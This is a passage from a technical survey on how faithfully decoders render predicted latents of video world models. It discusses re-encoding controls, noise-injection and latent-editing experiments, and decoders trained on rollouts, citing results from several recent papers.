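The gap can also understate the prediction error. A decoder with low gain along the drift, as in the Jacobian argument, produces nearly the same image from both latents, so the imagined row matches the re-encoded row even though the prediction is wrong.

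Decoding real frames can still rule out a poor decoder as the whole explanation for rollout error. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), encoding and decoding recorded frames gave a squared pixel error of 0.14 to 0.43 thousandths, while rollouts decoded by the same networks gave 11 to 34 thousandths. The paper concludes only that "autoencoding alone does not account for their rollout error". In a second control, the model received the actions from a different clip. On scenes like those in training, this raised the pixel error by about 100% in one experiment and by 62 to 77% in another. The renders therefore depended on the actions, so the decoder was not simply drawing stock scenes regardless of its input.

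*Valdi* (2026) trains each decoder on frames that its own agent collected, so the training images cover the kinds of scene the agent tends to visit. According to the paper, this ensures that decoded futures reflect the model's predictions "rather than an out-of-distribution mapping". It does make unfamiliar scenes less likely, but every training latent still came from the encoder, so the decoder was never trained on rollout latents that match no scene.

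### One-step and five-step predictions through the same decoder

An intermediate case between encoded frames and long rollouts makes it easier to judge how a decoder responds to predicted latents. In *ALPS*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained DINO-WM-type predictors on several frozen image encoders, including their own, ALPS. For each encoder, they also trained a decoder on 19,000 real Push-T frames. They rendered three latents for the same future moment, 25 simulator steps ahead. A separate probe, also trained only on encoded latents, estimated the block's position from each latent.

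| Latent, with the ALPS encoder | Perceptual difference from the true frame (LPIPS) | Probe's error in block position |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded from the true frame | 0.0068 | 3.1 units |
| Predicted one step ahead from encoded latents | 0.0083 | 3.6 units |
| Predicted by a five-step free-running rollout | 0.0203 | 6.6 units |

These figures are averages over 200 test clips in a workspace 512 units wide. The one-step predictions decoded almost as well as the encoded latents, although the decoder had never trained on predictions. So any error added by the predictor and any error from decoding unfamiliar latents were both small, unless they cancelled out. Most of the deterioration came from feeding predictions back into the model.

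The probe and the decoder also ranked the rollouts from the five encoders that Liu and colleagues compared in this way in the same order. C-RADIOv3 did best on both measures (0.0176 and 5.8 units) and SigLIP 2 did worst (0.0308 and 14.1 units). A quirk of one decoder is unlikely to explain the matching rankings, but a weakness shared by the probe and decoder could, because both were trained on the same kind of encoded latents. The decoder was also trained on noisy copies of the latents, which may have made it more tolerant of small departures from them than an ordinary post-hoc decoder.

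The average errors understate the error in harder cases. In the clip with the most motion, the block moved 117 units and turned 92 degrees. After five steps, the probe placed the ALPS model's block 22 units (about 10 pixels in a 224-pixel image) from its true position, up from 3 units after one step, with an angle error below 6 degrees. A viewer could see such an offset by comparing the render with the true frame, but would be unlikely to notice it in the render alone. For the other four encoders, the position error ranged from 2 to 89 units.

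Before rendering anything, Liu and colleagues made a check worth copying. They compared the world model's encoded latents with those in the decoder's training data. The cosine similarity was 1.000 for five encoders but 0.80 for DINOv2, because its world model used smaller images than its decoder had used. They therefore left DINOv2 out of the renders. Without the check, DINOv2's decoder would have received unfamiliar latents even for real frames.

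### Measuring the error in physical units

Pixel scores give little weight to a small offset that could ruin a plan. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, avoid the problem by decoding latents into physical quantities from the simulator, such as the block's position and angle, instead of images. Their decoder $D$ is a small network that learns from the encoded latents of real frames. They then freeze it and apply it to separate test episodes, using three formulas:

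$$E_{\text{repr}} = d\big(D(z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{pred}} = d\big(D(\hat z_{t+1}),\, s_{t+1}\big), \qquad E_{\text{excess}} = E_{\text{pred}} - E_{\text{repr}} .$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the true physical state, and $\hat z_{t+1}$ is a one-step prediction made with the true action. The function $d$ divides the squared error of each physical quantity by that quantity's variance, then averages over the quantities. $E_{\text{repr}}$ serves the same purpose as the re-encoded control. $E_{\text{excess}}$ is the additional error when a predicted latent replaces the encoded one.

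Cheung and He tested released LeWorldModel networks on three tasks. In the third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

| Task | $E_{\text{repr}}$ | $E_{\text{pred}}$ | $E_{\text{excess}}$ | Excess as a share of $E_{\text{pred}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 0.00074 | 22% |
| TwoRooms | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | 0.01014 | 99.7% |
| Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.00071 | 0.3% |

The excess is nearly equal for Push-T and Cube, and about 14 times higher for TwoRooms. Someone who saw only $E_{\text{pred}}$ would instead conclude that the Push-T model predicts about three times as well as the TwoRooms model and over 70 times as well as the Cube model.

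If a prediction is perfect, then $\hat z_{t+1} = z_{t+1}$ and the excess is exactly zero, however bad the decoder is. The reverse does not hold. Let $e = D(z_{t+1}) - s_{t+1}$ be the decoder's error on the encoded latent, and let $\delta = D(\hat z_{t+1}) - D(z_{t+1})$ be the amount by which its reading changes for the predicted latent. Leaving out the scaling, the excess for one transition is

$$\lVert e + \delta \rVert^2 - \lVert e \rVert^2 = \lVert \delta \rVert^2 + 2\,e \cdot \delta .$$

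The excess is zero if the drift doesn't change the decoder's reading, so that $\delta = 0$. It is also zero if the reading changes but the error stays the same size. Suppose the block is at 10.0 cm, and the decoder gives 10.3 cm from the encoded latent and 9.7 cm from the predicted one. Both readings are off by 0.3 cm, so the excess is zero even though they differ by 0.6 cm. The excess is negative if the reading from the predicted latent is the more accurate of the two.

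Averaging over thousands of transitions reduces the second problem. If the decoder's errors on encoded latents are unrelated to the changes in its readings, the cross term averages out and leaves $\lVert \delta \rVert^2$. But $\delta$ still depends on both how wrong the prediction is and how the decoder responds to it.

### Does the decoder extrapolate?

Cheung and He acknowledge that if predicted latents lie away from the encoder's outputs, part of the excess may come from the decoder having to extrapolate. To test this, they compared the excess with latent drift, which they can measure without a decoder. They trained the Push-T model for five more epochs, with three random seeds, and saved the network after each epoch. Across the 15 saved networks, average excess and average drift had a correlation of 0.85. For individual Push-T transitions, the correlation was 0.012.

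They conclude that the two measures agree well enough to compare whole models, and they obtained the same main results with drift alone. This supports their comparisons, but it doesn't show that the decoder rendered the predicted latents correctly. If the excess came entirely from extrapolation and grew as latents moved away from the encoder's outputs, networks with more drift would also have more excess, and the correlation could still be 0.85. Extra training also reduced both quantities, so some of the correlation may reflect only a shared trend.

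Across individual Push-T transitions, the size of the drift has almost no linear relationship with how much worse the decoder reads the prediction than the real frame. This may be because the effect of drift on the decoder depends on the drift's direction as well as its length, and because the cross term in the excess adds noise. The correlation was also about zero on Cube (−0.007), but it ranged from 0.34 to 0.59 on TwoRooms. Cheung and He suggest that TwoRooms differs because its state is just a position in two dimensions, so most drift changes that position.

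### Little power on the Cube task

On Cube, almost all the measured error is already present when the decoder reads the encoded latent of the real next frame, so Cheung and He conclude that their method has little power there. An average error near 0.24 could arise if the decoder read seven of the nine physical quantities well and did no better than guessing the average for the other two. A predictor could then get those two badly wrong without increasing the excess. This is plausible because Maes and colleagues also found that LeWorldModel's encoded latents held little information about the gripper's rotation on Cube.

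The large decoder error complicates another result. Cheung and He report that the Cube predictor does worse than a baseline that assumes everything keeps moving at its current velocity. But the baseline works from the true physical state, while the model's prediction has to pass through the decoder. Even a perfect predictor would lower $E_{\text{pred}}$ only from 0.2449 to 0.2442, so it would also do worse than the baseline.

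Giving each predictor an action from a different transition multiplied $E_{\text{pred}}$ by 29.1 on Push-T but only by 2.1 on Cube, which the paper describes as the weakest sensitivity to actions. After subtracting the decoder's error, however, the excess on Cube rises from 0.0007 to about 0.27, a factor of several hundred. Decoded frames can therefore reveal some kinds of bad prediction on this task, and the tiny excess with correct actions is modest evidence that the predictor avoids those errors.

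### More accurate decoded predictions and better plans

Cheung and He developed the protocol to test whether accurate one-step predictions lead to successful plans. On Push-T, the first extra epoch of training reduced $E_{\text{pred}}$ by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. The next four epochs reduced the error by another 11%, while success rose by only 0.2 points. On TwoRooms, extra training reduced the error by 93% and changed success by −0.7 points, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

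Their test can't detect small improvements in planning, because each score came from 50 trials, and on Cube the success rate of an unmodified network varied by 26 points between random seeds. The prediction measurements also cover only single steps, whereas planning uses free-running rollouts. Even so, a large improvement in decoded one-step predictions does not guarantee a noticeable improvement in planning.

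### Comparing a forecast with a copy of the present

A decoded forecast can score well without predicting any change. In most robot videos, the table, walls and camera stay still, so a picture of the present already matches most of the future frame. Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use that picture as a baseline in *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn*. They study the image encoder of robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. They trained small versions of it to forecast how its own features would change over the next 24 video frames.

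They compared two designs. In one, the features of each image patch predict the change in that patch. In the other, extra tokens, which are additional vectors appended to the model's input, make the predictions. In both, the model adds its predicted change $\hat r_t$ to the current features $z_t$. Kim and colleagues trained a pixel decoder for each encoder on real frames from 35 episodes and tested it on 15 others. They compared three renders with the true future frame: $D(z_t)$, which copies the present; $D(z_t + \hat r_t)$, the forecast; and $D(z_{t+24})$, which decodes the true future features. They call the last one the oracle, and it is the same as a re-encoded control. If $m_c$, $m_f$ and $m_o$ are the mean squared pixel errors of the copy, the forecast and the oracle, the score is

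$$G = \frac{m_c - m_f}{m_c - m_o} .$$

A copy of the present scores 0, and a forecast as good as the oracle scores 1. If the squared errors were 10 for the copy, 6 for the forecast and 2 for the oracle, the forecast would score 0.5.

The patch design scored 45.0% and the extra-token design 0.3%. For pixels that changed, the scores were 56.4% and 3.0%. The extra-token design produced pictures hardly better than a copy of the current frame.

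A weak decoder could have caused that failure, so Kim and colleagues measured how the amount of change in the renders varied with the amount in the real video. When they decoded the true future features, the slope was 0.925 for the patch design and 1.014 for the extra-token design, so both decoders could render changes at close to full size. When they decoded the forecasts, the slopes fell to 0.535 and 0.013. This is good evidence that the extra-token forecasts looked static because they contained very little change that the decoder could render, rather than because the decoder was bad at rendering movement.

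The slope of 0.535 is harder to interpret, because either the model or the decoder could be responsible. A model that averages over several possible movements would predict too little change, and a faithful decoder would reproduce that error. But a decoder might also render too little movement when its input features lie between those of two ordinary scenes. Comparison with the oracle can't separate these explanations, because the oracle's features come from a real frame.

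In another experiment, both designs predicted the features of a single frozen encoder, so one decoder could serve both. The patch design scored 48.2% and the extra-token design 37.8%. Different decoders could not have caused this remaining difference. The experiment also shows that extra tokens don't have to produce near-copies, since their score depended heavily on which features they predicted.

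### A block that shrinks when the robot touches it

A more specific test is to measure one object in the render and see when it goes wrong. In *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained a DINO-WM model on a version of Push-T with four block shapes and tested it on those and three new ones. The model imagined the results of 25 actions from a single frame. Yin and colleagues decoded these predictions, counted the pixels close to the block's colour, and divided each count by the count in the re-encoded true frame, so a value of 1 means the block kept its full area.

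| Block | Robot not touching it | Robot touching it |
|---|---|---|
| Training shapes | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| New shapes | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.76 at the first step, falling to 0.64 by the fifth |

The new shapes lost about a third of their area when the robot pushed them. Yin and colleagues argue that the loss comes mainly from errors in predicting the interaction, because the same decoder drew the new shapes almost whole when nothing touched them. They add that the decoder's response to unusual predicted features may also contribute.

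Their argument rules out the explanation that the decoder can't draw new shapes, but it is less effective against the explanation that the decoder struggles with unfamiliar latents. An untouched block stays where it was, so the model can predict it well by nearly copying its features from the encoded frame. When a block is pushed, the model must produce new features, which are the most likely to differ from the decoder's training data. Contact therefore changes the difficulty for the predictor and the decoder at the same time. The smaller but clear loss for training shapes suggests that unfamiliar geometry isn't the only cause.

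Blur may also explain part of the loss of area. Yin and colleagues counted a pixel only if its colour was within a distance of 40 from the block's colour on a 0 to 255 scale. If the model's prediction averages several possible positions of the block, the decoder may draw edges too pale to count. The count would then fall even though the render still contained a faint version of the whole block. The score can also be too high, because a full-sized block in the wrong place would score 1.

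Decoded predictions in *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) show averaging more directly. In the paper's Teleport task, an agent can end up at different destinations by chance. Renders from LeWorldModel and another model that predicts a single future initially merged the destinations, while renders from the paper's own model, which samples possible futures, kept them separate. The decoders for the two single-future models were trained with the encoders frozen. Theory predicts this merging under squared-error training, but the render alone can't show how much of the mixture was in the latent. The paper also describes a denoising step used only for its pictures. Such a step can make a render easier to read, but the picture then no longer comes from exactly the latent the model predicted.

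### Objects that the latent doesn't contain

Sometimes a decoder draws an object even though the latent holds almost no information about its position. Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, built LeWAM, which predicts both future latents and robot actions. They added distractors, objects that don't affect the task, to its training videos. Push-T gained a moving dot and a sliding bar, and Lift, in which a robot arm picks up an object, gained two wobbling grey boxes.

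After training LeWAM, Hegde and colleagues froze it and trained an image decoder on its latents. In the imagined Push-T frames, the dot and bar were almost completely missing. In Lift, the boxes were either missing or in the wrong place. The researchers believe the misplaced boxes are "an artifact of the decoder hallucinating".

Linear probes on LeWAM's encoded latents explained essentially none of the variation in the distractors' positions on either Push-T or Lift, though they explained 81% of the variation in the task-relevant state on Push-T and 42% on Lift. Probes on a comparison model that learned by reconstructing images explained 79% of the variation in the distractors' positions on Push-T and 86% on Lift. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but LeWAM's latents probably did not contain precise, easily usable positions for the distractors.

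If an ordinary decoder was trained to minimise squared pixel error, its best output for an unknown position would then be the average of the training images that fit the rest of the latent. A small dot that travels widely would almost disappear in this average, while a large box that wobbles around one spot would remain visible near its usual position. This matches the missing dot on Push-T and some of the misplaced boxes in Lift. It doesn't require the rollout latents to differ from those the decoder was trained on, because the decoder could make the same mistake with the latent of a real frame.

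Hegde and colleagues report that the T-shaped block's location was clear but its rotation was blurry, both in the frames LeWAM received as input and in those it imagined. The blur was present before the rollout began, so the predictor can't be its only cause. Re-encoded frames from the same moments as the imagined ones would allow a similar check for the grey boxes. If the boxes were just as misplaced there, their misplacement could be explained without a prediction error or an unfamiliar latent.

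## Experiments that add noise to latents or edit them

Rollout comparisons can't separate the predictor's errors from the decoder's, because nobody knows exactly how the predicted latent went wrong. An experimenter can remove the predictor from the test by encoding a real image, changing the latent by a known amount, decoding it, and measuring how the picture changes. Any change then comes from the decoder's response to the altered latent.

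Most experiments of this kind use image generators instead of world models. In these generators, one network produces new latents and a decoder turns them into images. The decoder is usually trained only on encoded latents, so it faces much the same problem as a world model's decoder.

### Measuring the response to noise

The commonest change is Gaussian noise. The experimenter adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every number in the latent. If $\varepsilon$ is a vector of such amounts with standard deviation 1, the earlier formula for the average change in the image reduces, for small $\sigma$, to

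$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z + \sigma\varepsilon) - D(z) \rVert^2 \approx \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J).$$

The experiment therefore measures the decoder's gain summed over all directions, and doubling the noise should quadruple the squared change in the image.

*Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder*, the source of the toy decoder described earlier, also tested a real decoder. Its encoder takes features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and adds the colour and texture they lack. Noise of 0.1 raised the squared error of the decoded photographs about 29-fold. Doubling the noise multiplied the added error by only about 2.6, so the small-noise formula no longer held at this level.

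Another system tolerated small amounts of noise better. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (Calvo-González and Fleuret, 2026) introduces FlatDINO, which compresses 256 DINOv2 patch vectors into 32 shorter vectors. Decoded images looked unchanged with noise below 0.2 and deteriorated above that. This was a judgement by eye, without scores, and noise levels are not directly comparable between papers because latents differ in scale.

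Above a noise level of 0.2, the images deteriorated faster than with the same noise added directly to the DINOv2 features. Calvo-González and Fleuret explain that compression packs the information into fewer numbers, so the same noise displaces the features further. If they are right, errors in a heavily compressed latent might degrade the decoded image more, although they did not test a world model.

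They also ran frames from Push-T through DINOv2 and a decoder trained on ImageNet photographs. The shapes survived, but the robot and block changed colour, although the latents were unaltered. Yin and colleagues' measure, or any other that counts pixels close to the block's colour, could register this as damage to the block. Decoding unaltered latents from the environment being studied is therefore a useful check before testing altered ones.

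### What a decoder learns from noisy latents

Developers can make a decoder less sensitive by adding noise to its training latents while keeping the original image as the target. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) did this for three frozen image encoders. They scaled each patch vector to a variance of 1 and drew noise levels at random, with a typical size of 0.8, so the noise was often nearly as large as the latent.

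They then scored 50,000 generated images, and separately scored reconstructions of real ones, using FID. Lower scores are better.

| Encoder | Reconstructions, clean training | Reconstructions, noisy training | Generated images, clean training | Generated images, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 0.57 | 4.81 | 4.28 |
| SigLIP2-B | 0.53 | 0.82 | 6.69 | 4.93 |
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 0.28 | 16.14 | 8.38 |

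Training the decoder on noisy latents improved the generated images for every encoder and slightly worsened the reconstructions. The encoders were frozen, so changing the decoder did not change the latents that the generator had to learn. The improvement is therefore good evidence that decoders trained on clean latents handled generated latents badly.

MAE-B had the best reconstructions but the worst generated images, so an excellent result on the re-encoded control is weak evidence of how a decoder will handle latents from another network. MAE-B also gained most from noise, even though Chen and Zhou found that its decoder, unlike the DINOv2-B one, was less sensitive in the directions where encoded latents vary least. Excess sensitivity in those directions therefore can't explain the whole pattern. The generator may have produced worse latents for MAE-B, leaving its decoder with more to correct.

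For a decoder that already reconstructs well, training with a small amount of noise is roughly equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(z+\sigma\varepsilon) - o \rVert^2 \approx \lVert D(z) - o \rVert^2 + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J).$$

The penalty reduces gain in every direction, including directions in which the picture ought to change. This is one reason that reconstructions lose detail.

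With more noise, several training images could have produced the same noisy latent $\tilde z$. The output that minimises squared error is then a weighted average of the training images $o_i$, whose clean latents are $z_i$:

$$D^*(\tilde z) = \sum_i w_i\,o_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \tilde z - z_i \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In the circle example, a decoder trained on clean latents could add an arbitrary image $h$ at points off the circle without increasing its training loss. Noisy training puts latents at those points, and the formula specifies what the decoder should draw there.

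Suppose the noise is 0.2 and the object is equally likely to be anywhere on the track. For the latent $(1, 0)$, which represents a real scene, the best decoder draws the object at 0 degrees, blurred by about 12 degrees to either side. For $(0.5, 0)$, the average of two futures at ±60 degrees, it draws the object in the same place, blurred by about 17 degrees to either side. The picture now follows the nearest-scene standard, but neither future puts the object there, and the picture differs from one of a real scene only in being slightly blurrier. Zheng and colleagues also used an adversarial loss, which rewards realistic images and could remove that difference.

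### A steadier picture shows less of the error

With the DINOv3-based decoder, a viewer can lose a lot of information about latent error. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* compares the original decoder with two versions fine-tuned on noisy latents. PSNR measures squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better and a fall of 10 means ten times the error. For LPIPS, lower is better.

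| Noise in decoder training | PSNR, clean latent | PSNR, noise 0.1 | PSNR, noise 0.2 | LPIPS, clean latent | LPIPS, noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 0.015 | 0.466 |
| Random, 0 to 0.2 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 0.018 | 0.100 |
| Always 0.1 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 0.092 | 0.093 |

When the decoder is trained at a fixed noise level of 0.1, LPIPS is almost identical for clean and noisy latents. According to the paper, this decoder no longer uses fine detail in the latent. That would suit a developer who wants attractive images, but someone inspecting a world model would no longer be able to see errors of that size. The decoder trained on random noise levels is a compromise, because noise still degrades its images, though far less than those of the original decoder. Noise training may also have hidden some of the error in the one-step predictions of Liu and colleagues,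 whose decoder was trained partly on noisy latents.

A developer can also add noise just before decoding. In the DINOv3-based system, FID improved as the noise added to generated latents rose to about 0.08, then worsened slightly with more noise. This noise masks fine detail in the latent whether that detail is right or wrong, so adding it makes little sense when the render is meant for diagnosis. Researchers who have frozen their world model can instead train one decoder on clean latents and another on noisy latents, and show the renders from both.

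### Decoding in several steps

A decoder that works in stages might be able to correct its input while producing an image. In *RAC*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a decoder that stretches a latent to the size of the image, then applies the same network four times, moving closer to the final image each time. They compared it with TAESD, a small decoder that produces the image in one step.

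One experiment added noise to the latents of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in proportion to each latent's standard deviation. *Output drift* is the mean squared difference between the images decoded from the noisy and clean latents.

| Relative noise | Reduction in output drift with RAC | Fall in PSNR, TAESD | Fall in PSNR, RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80.2% | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 70.1% | 1.69 | 1.25 |
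| 0.3 | 60.8% | 3.23 | 2.54 |
| 0.5 | 44.6% | 6.34 | 5.55 |

RAC's advantage is much smaller when measured by PSNR, which compares the noisy render with the original photograph. At a noise level of 0.1, its output drift is 80% lower, but its PSNR loss is only 30% lower.

Fang and colleagues conclude that decoding in several steps can progressively correct deviations, but their experiment doesn't isolate that cause. The two decoders differ in design and training, and each received noisy versions of its own system's latents. RAC's training also injects a little noise at every step, which could make it less sensitive to noise even without any correction. Running the same RAC decoder on the same noisy latents with one step and with four would be a better test.

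If a decoder corrects its input, the picture no longer shows the latent that the predictor supplied. For example, the decoder might draw a whole block from a latent that encodes a half-dissolved one. The picture would be easier to recognise, but the viewer couldn't tell how much the decoder had repaired.

### Why random noise is a weak stand-in for drift

Gaussian noise is spread equally over all directions in latent space, so in Push-T almost all of it moves a latent away from those of real scenes. When a predictor moves the block too far left, a much larger share of its error can lie in the few directions that lead to other scenes. A decoder that ignores random noise may therefore still draw the block in the wrong place, which is correct if the latent represents the block there.

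Adding noise to a latent also tends to lengthen it, whereas averaging latents tends to shorten them. In the system of Zheng and colleagues, a patch vector has 768 numbers and a length of 27.7. Adding noise of 0.8 increases the length to about 35.5, and averaging two such vectors that point in perpendicular directions gives a length of 19.6. Training with that much noise therefore exposes the decoder to many vectors that are too long, but a predictor that averages over possible futures tends to output vectors that are too short.

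The effect of latent errors also depends on whether they are correlated across neighbouring patches. Suppose a block covers 16 patches, and each patch encodes the block's position with an independent error of 0.2. A decoder that averages the 16 positions reduces the error to 0.05. If the predictor has instead shifted the whole block by 0.2, every patch has the same error and averaging doesn't reduce it.

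Drift also persists over time because each prediction starts from the previous one, so it can move the decoded block smoothly to the wrong place. Fresh noise in every frame would instead make the block jitter, which a viewer could easily notice.

An experimenter could make the noise more realistic by measuring real rollout errors and drawing noise with the same covariance. This would reproduce the directions in which errors usually point and, if the measurements cover whole sequences, some of the way errors persist over time. It wouldn't reproduce an error that depends on the scene, such as one that appears only when the robot touches the block. Training the decoder on actual rollouts avoids this, but the original frame may be the wrong target, since a drifted latent can represent a different scene.

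Adding noise during training can still improve a predictor. *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model of Rocket League, a video game in which cars play football. In one comparison, a predictor trained on clean past frames had an FID of 32.5 after four seconds of rollout, compared with 10.7 for one trained on frames with varying amounts of noise. The noise-trained predictor also learned from every frame of a clip at once instead of only the next one, so the noise may not account for all of the improvement.

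They also added noise to the past latents during rollouts. This made little difference to a model with a pretrained encoder or to one with an encoder trained from scratch. A third model, whose encoder was trained from scratch while also imitating DINO features, collapsed over a long rollout without noise and recovered when a small amount was added. How much noise helps evidently depends on the latent space, even when the predictor has the same design.

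MIRA's decoder was trained without noise added to its latents, yet the image quality of MIRA's rollouts stayed steady for five minutes. Hu and colleagues attribute this to smooth pretrained features. Similar game states have similar latents, so "a wrong prediction stays valid and is absorbed". They inferred this from the quality of long rollouts and did not test the decoder directly. If they are right, a steady video may faithfully show latents that encode the wrong positions of the cars and ball.

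### Interpolation, concept directions and swaps

Adding noise to latents measures how strongly a decoder responds but doesn't reveal what a particular part of a latent means, so researchers also edit latents deliberately. One method, interpolation, decodes points on a straight line between two encoded latents. A smooth sequence of pictures can suggest that the model represents the scenes in between.

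The circle example shows why this can mislead. The straight line from +60 to −60 degrees cuts across the circle, so none of the points between its ends is the latent of a real scene. A decoder that uses only a latent's direction from the centre would still draw a sharp object moving smoothly through 0 degrees. To follow real scenes, the edit would have to move along the circle.

Another method moves a latent along a concept direction, which usually comes from a linear probe. A probe is good at reading a quantity, but its direction is not necessarily the one in which latents move when that quantity changes. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the latents and $c$ is their covariance with the quantity $y$, then

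$$w_{\text{probe}} = \Sigma^{-1}c, \qquad w_{\text{change}} = \frac{c}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}.$$

Here $w_{\text{change}}$ is the average change in the latent, under a linear fit, when $y$ rises by one unit.

For example, suppose a latent contains two numbers, $z_1 = a + p$ and $z_2 = p$, where $a$ is the block's angle, $p$ is the robot's position, and the two vary independently. A perfect probe for the angle computes $z_1 - z_2$, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Moving the latent by $t$ along that direction changes the angle by $2t$ but also moves the robot by $-t$. A faithful render would show both changes, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the model links the block's angle to the robot's position. Moving the latent along $(1, 0)$ would turn the block without moving the robot.

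Editing a latent along a probe direction can also move it away from those of real scenes. A probe may rely on directions in which latents vary very little, if those help it cancel out other influences. A decoder like the DINOv2-B one that Chen and Zhou tested is especially sensitive to changes in those directions, so artefacts in the picture may come from the choice of direction.

Some world models store each object in its own vector, called a *slot*. Researchers can swap slots between scenes, for example to put a block from one scene into another. The resulting scene may be impossible, with the block overlapping a robot, even if each slot came from a real frame.

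Calvo-González and Fleuret made a related edit, setting each of FlatDINO's 32 vectors to zero in turn across 10,000 photographs. Most vectors affected one compact region of the image, while one had a diffuse effect, concentrated in the background. In a version with 16 vectors, most affected horizontal stripes. The vectors therefore corresponded mainly to regions rather than objects, so swapping them would not cleanly swap two objects. Zero vectors may also be unlike the decoder's usual inputs, in which case some of the damage could come from that mismatch rather than from the missing information.

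### Starting imagination from synthesised latents

DreamerV3 normally starts imagined rollouts from latents of past situations. *Mind Dreamer* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that takes such a latent and random noise and outputs a new starting latent. The network learns to favour starting latents that are likely to lead to high reward or about which the world model is uncertain.

Seeking latents about which a world model is uncertain is risky, because the model may be most uncertain about latents that represent nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore added a two-part constraint. The first part penalises latents from which the predictor's next steps are very uncertain. The second decodes the new latent, re-encodes the picture, and penalises any difference between the re-encoded latent and the original one.

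On 20 simulated control tasks, Mind Dreamer needed an average of 335,000 steps to reach 90% of its peak performance, compared with 558,000 for DreamerV3. Without the constraint, Mind Dreamer did not beat DreamerV3. This suggests that keeping synthesised latents close to ones the model can handle matters a great deal. The researchers removed both parts of the constraint together, so the result doesn't show that the decode-and-re-encode part was responsible.

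Xu and colleagues also report that the constraint made the re-encoding error 43.5 times lower than for ordinary transitions. The network had learned to reduce a closely related error, so a low value is not independent evidence that the latents represent real scenes. DreamerV3's encoder also uses the agent's memory as well as the image, so if the check reuses a wrong memory, the encoder may reproduce the latent because of that memory.

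The benefits in these experiments were measured by task rewards, which don't establish whether the decoded images of synthesised latents were faithful. FlatDINO's edits involved photographs and no predictor or policy. Together, these experiments provide little evidence of what a decoded edit reveals about a world model.

### Checks for an edited render

A render of an edited latent is more convincing if the unedited latent decodes well and the edit affects the intended quantity more clearly than random edits of the same norm do. The study of conserved quantities made a similar comparison, testing its corrections against random constraints of matched norm.

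Re-encoding the decoded picture should also recover the edited latent. In the circle example, the interpolated latent $(0.5, 0)$ may decode to a sharp object at 0 degrees, but the encoder maps that picture to $(1, 0)$. The two latents are 0.5 apart, half the circle's radius, so the picture did not represent the edited latent well. This distance is the round-trip residual, which can also serve as a warning signal in rollouts.

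A small residual isn't enough to show that a picture is faithful to the latent, because the predictor or policy may depend on the part of the latent that re-encoding changed. Suppose an encoder stores a block's angle twice, once divided by 10 and once divided by 1,000. A block at 90 degrees has the latent $(9, 0.09)$. Someone edits the latent of an unturned block from $(0, 0)$ to $(9, 0)$, and a decoder that uses only the first number draws the block turned by 90 degrees. Re-encoding that picture gives $(9, 0.09)$, so the residual is 1% of the length of the edit. A policy that uses only the second number would still act on the edited latent as if the block had not turned.

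The remaining check is to run the rest of the model on the edited latent. In Push-T, a researcher could apply the same push to the original and edited latents and see whether the predictor moves the block as it should for the angle shown in the decoded image. Measuring the outcome with a separate probe would avoid relying on the decoder again. If a simulator is available, the researcher can also place a block at the intended angle, encode that frame, and compare the predictions from its latent with those from the edited one.

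## Experiments that train the decoder on rollouts

Developers can train a decoder on latents that contain the world model's own errors, instead of imitating those errors with random noise. They run the world model forward from a recorded frame, decode each rollout latent, and train the decoder to match the frame the camera recorded at that moment.

### From PlaNet to physics models

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, a predecessor of Dreamer that controls simulated robots by planning in latent space. Hafner and colleagues considered observation overshooting, a training method in which the model predicts many steps ahead and the decoder turns every prediction into an observation. Amos, Dinh and colleagues had used this method in *Learning Awareness Models* (2018) to predict 132 sensor readings from a simulated robot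 hand. Their model predicted several steps ahead from every timestep of a recording, and its decoder learned from all the predictions.

Decoding images takes far more computation than decoding sensor readings. PlaNet trained on clips of 50 frames, so predicting from each frame to every later one would add 1,225 decoded images per clip to the usual 50. Hafner and colleagues judged this method "typically too expensive in image domains", so they compared the multi-step predictions with encoded latents, which trains the predictor without decoding more images. PlaNet's final version did not need this comparison, although it helped some other models. *SkipWorld* (2026), a world model for visual navigation, also trains its predictor on its own rollouts with latents as the only targets.

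Most of the computation that worried Hafner and colleagues comes from starting a rollout at every frame. A single rollout per clip would add at most 49 images to decode.

Researchers later applied the idea to *reduced-order models*, which are fast approximations of physics simulations. Their models also have an encoder, a rule for advancing the latent, and a decoder. *Rollout-LaSDI* (Stephany and Choi, 2025) compresses a field of 2,601 values into five numbers that follow a linear differential equation. In training, the model encodes a state, advances the latent to a random later time, decodes it, and compares the result with the reference simulation. On the two-dimensional Burgers equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, adding this comparison to the loss cut the largest error across 121 settings by a factor of three and the median error by a factor of two. *Higher-Order LaSDI*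 (Stephany, Anderson and Choi, 2025) extends the method to equations with several time derivatives, such as those that describe waves.

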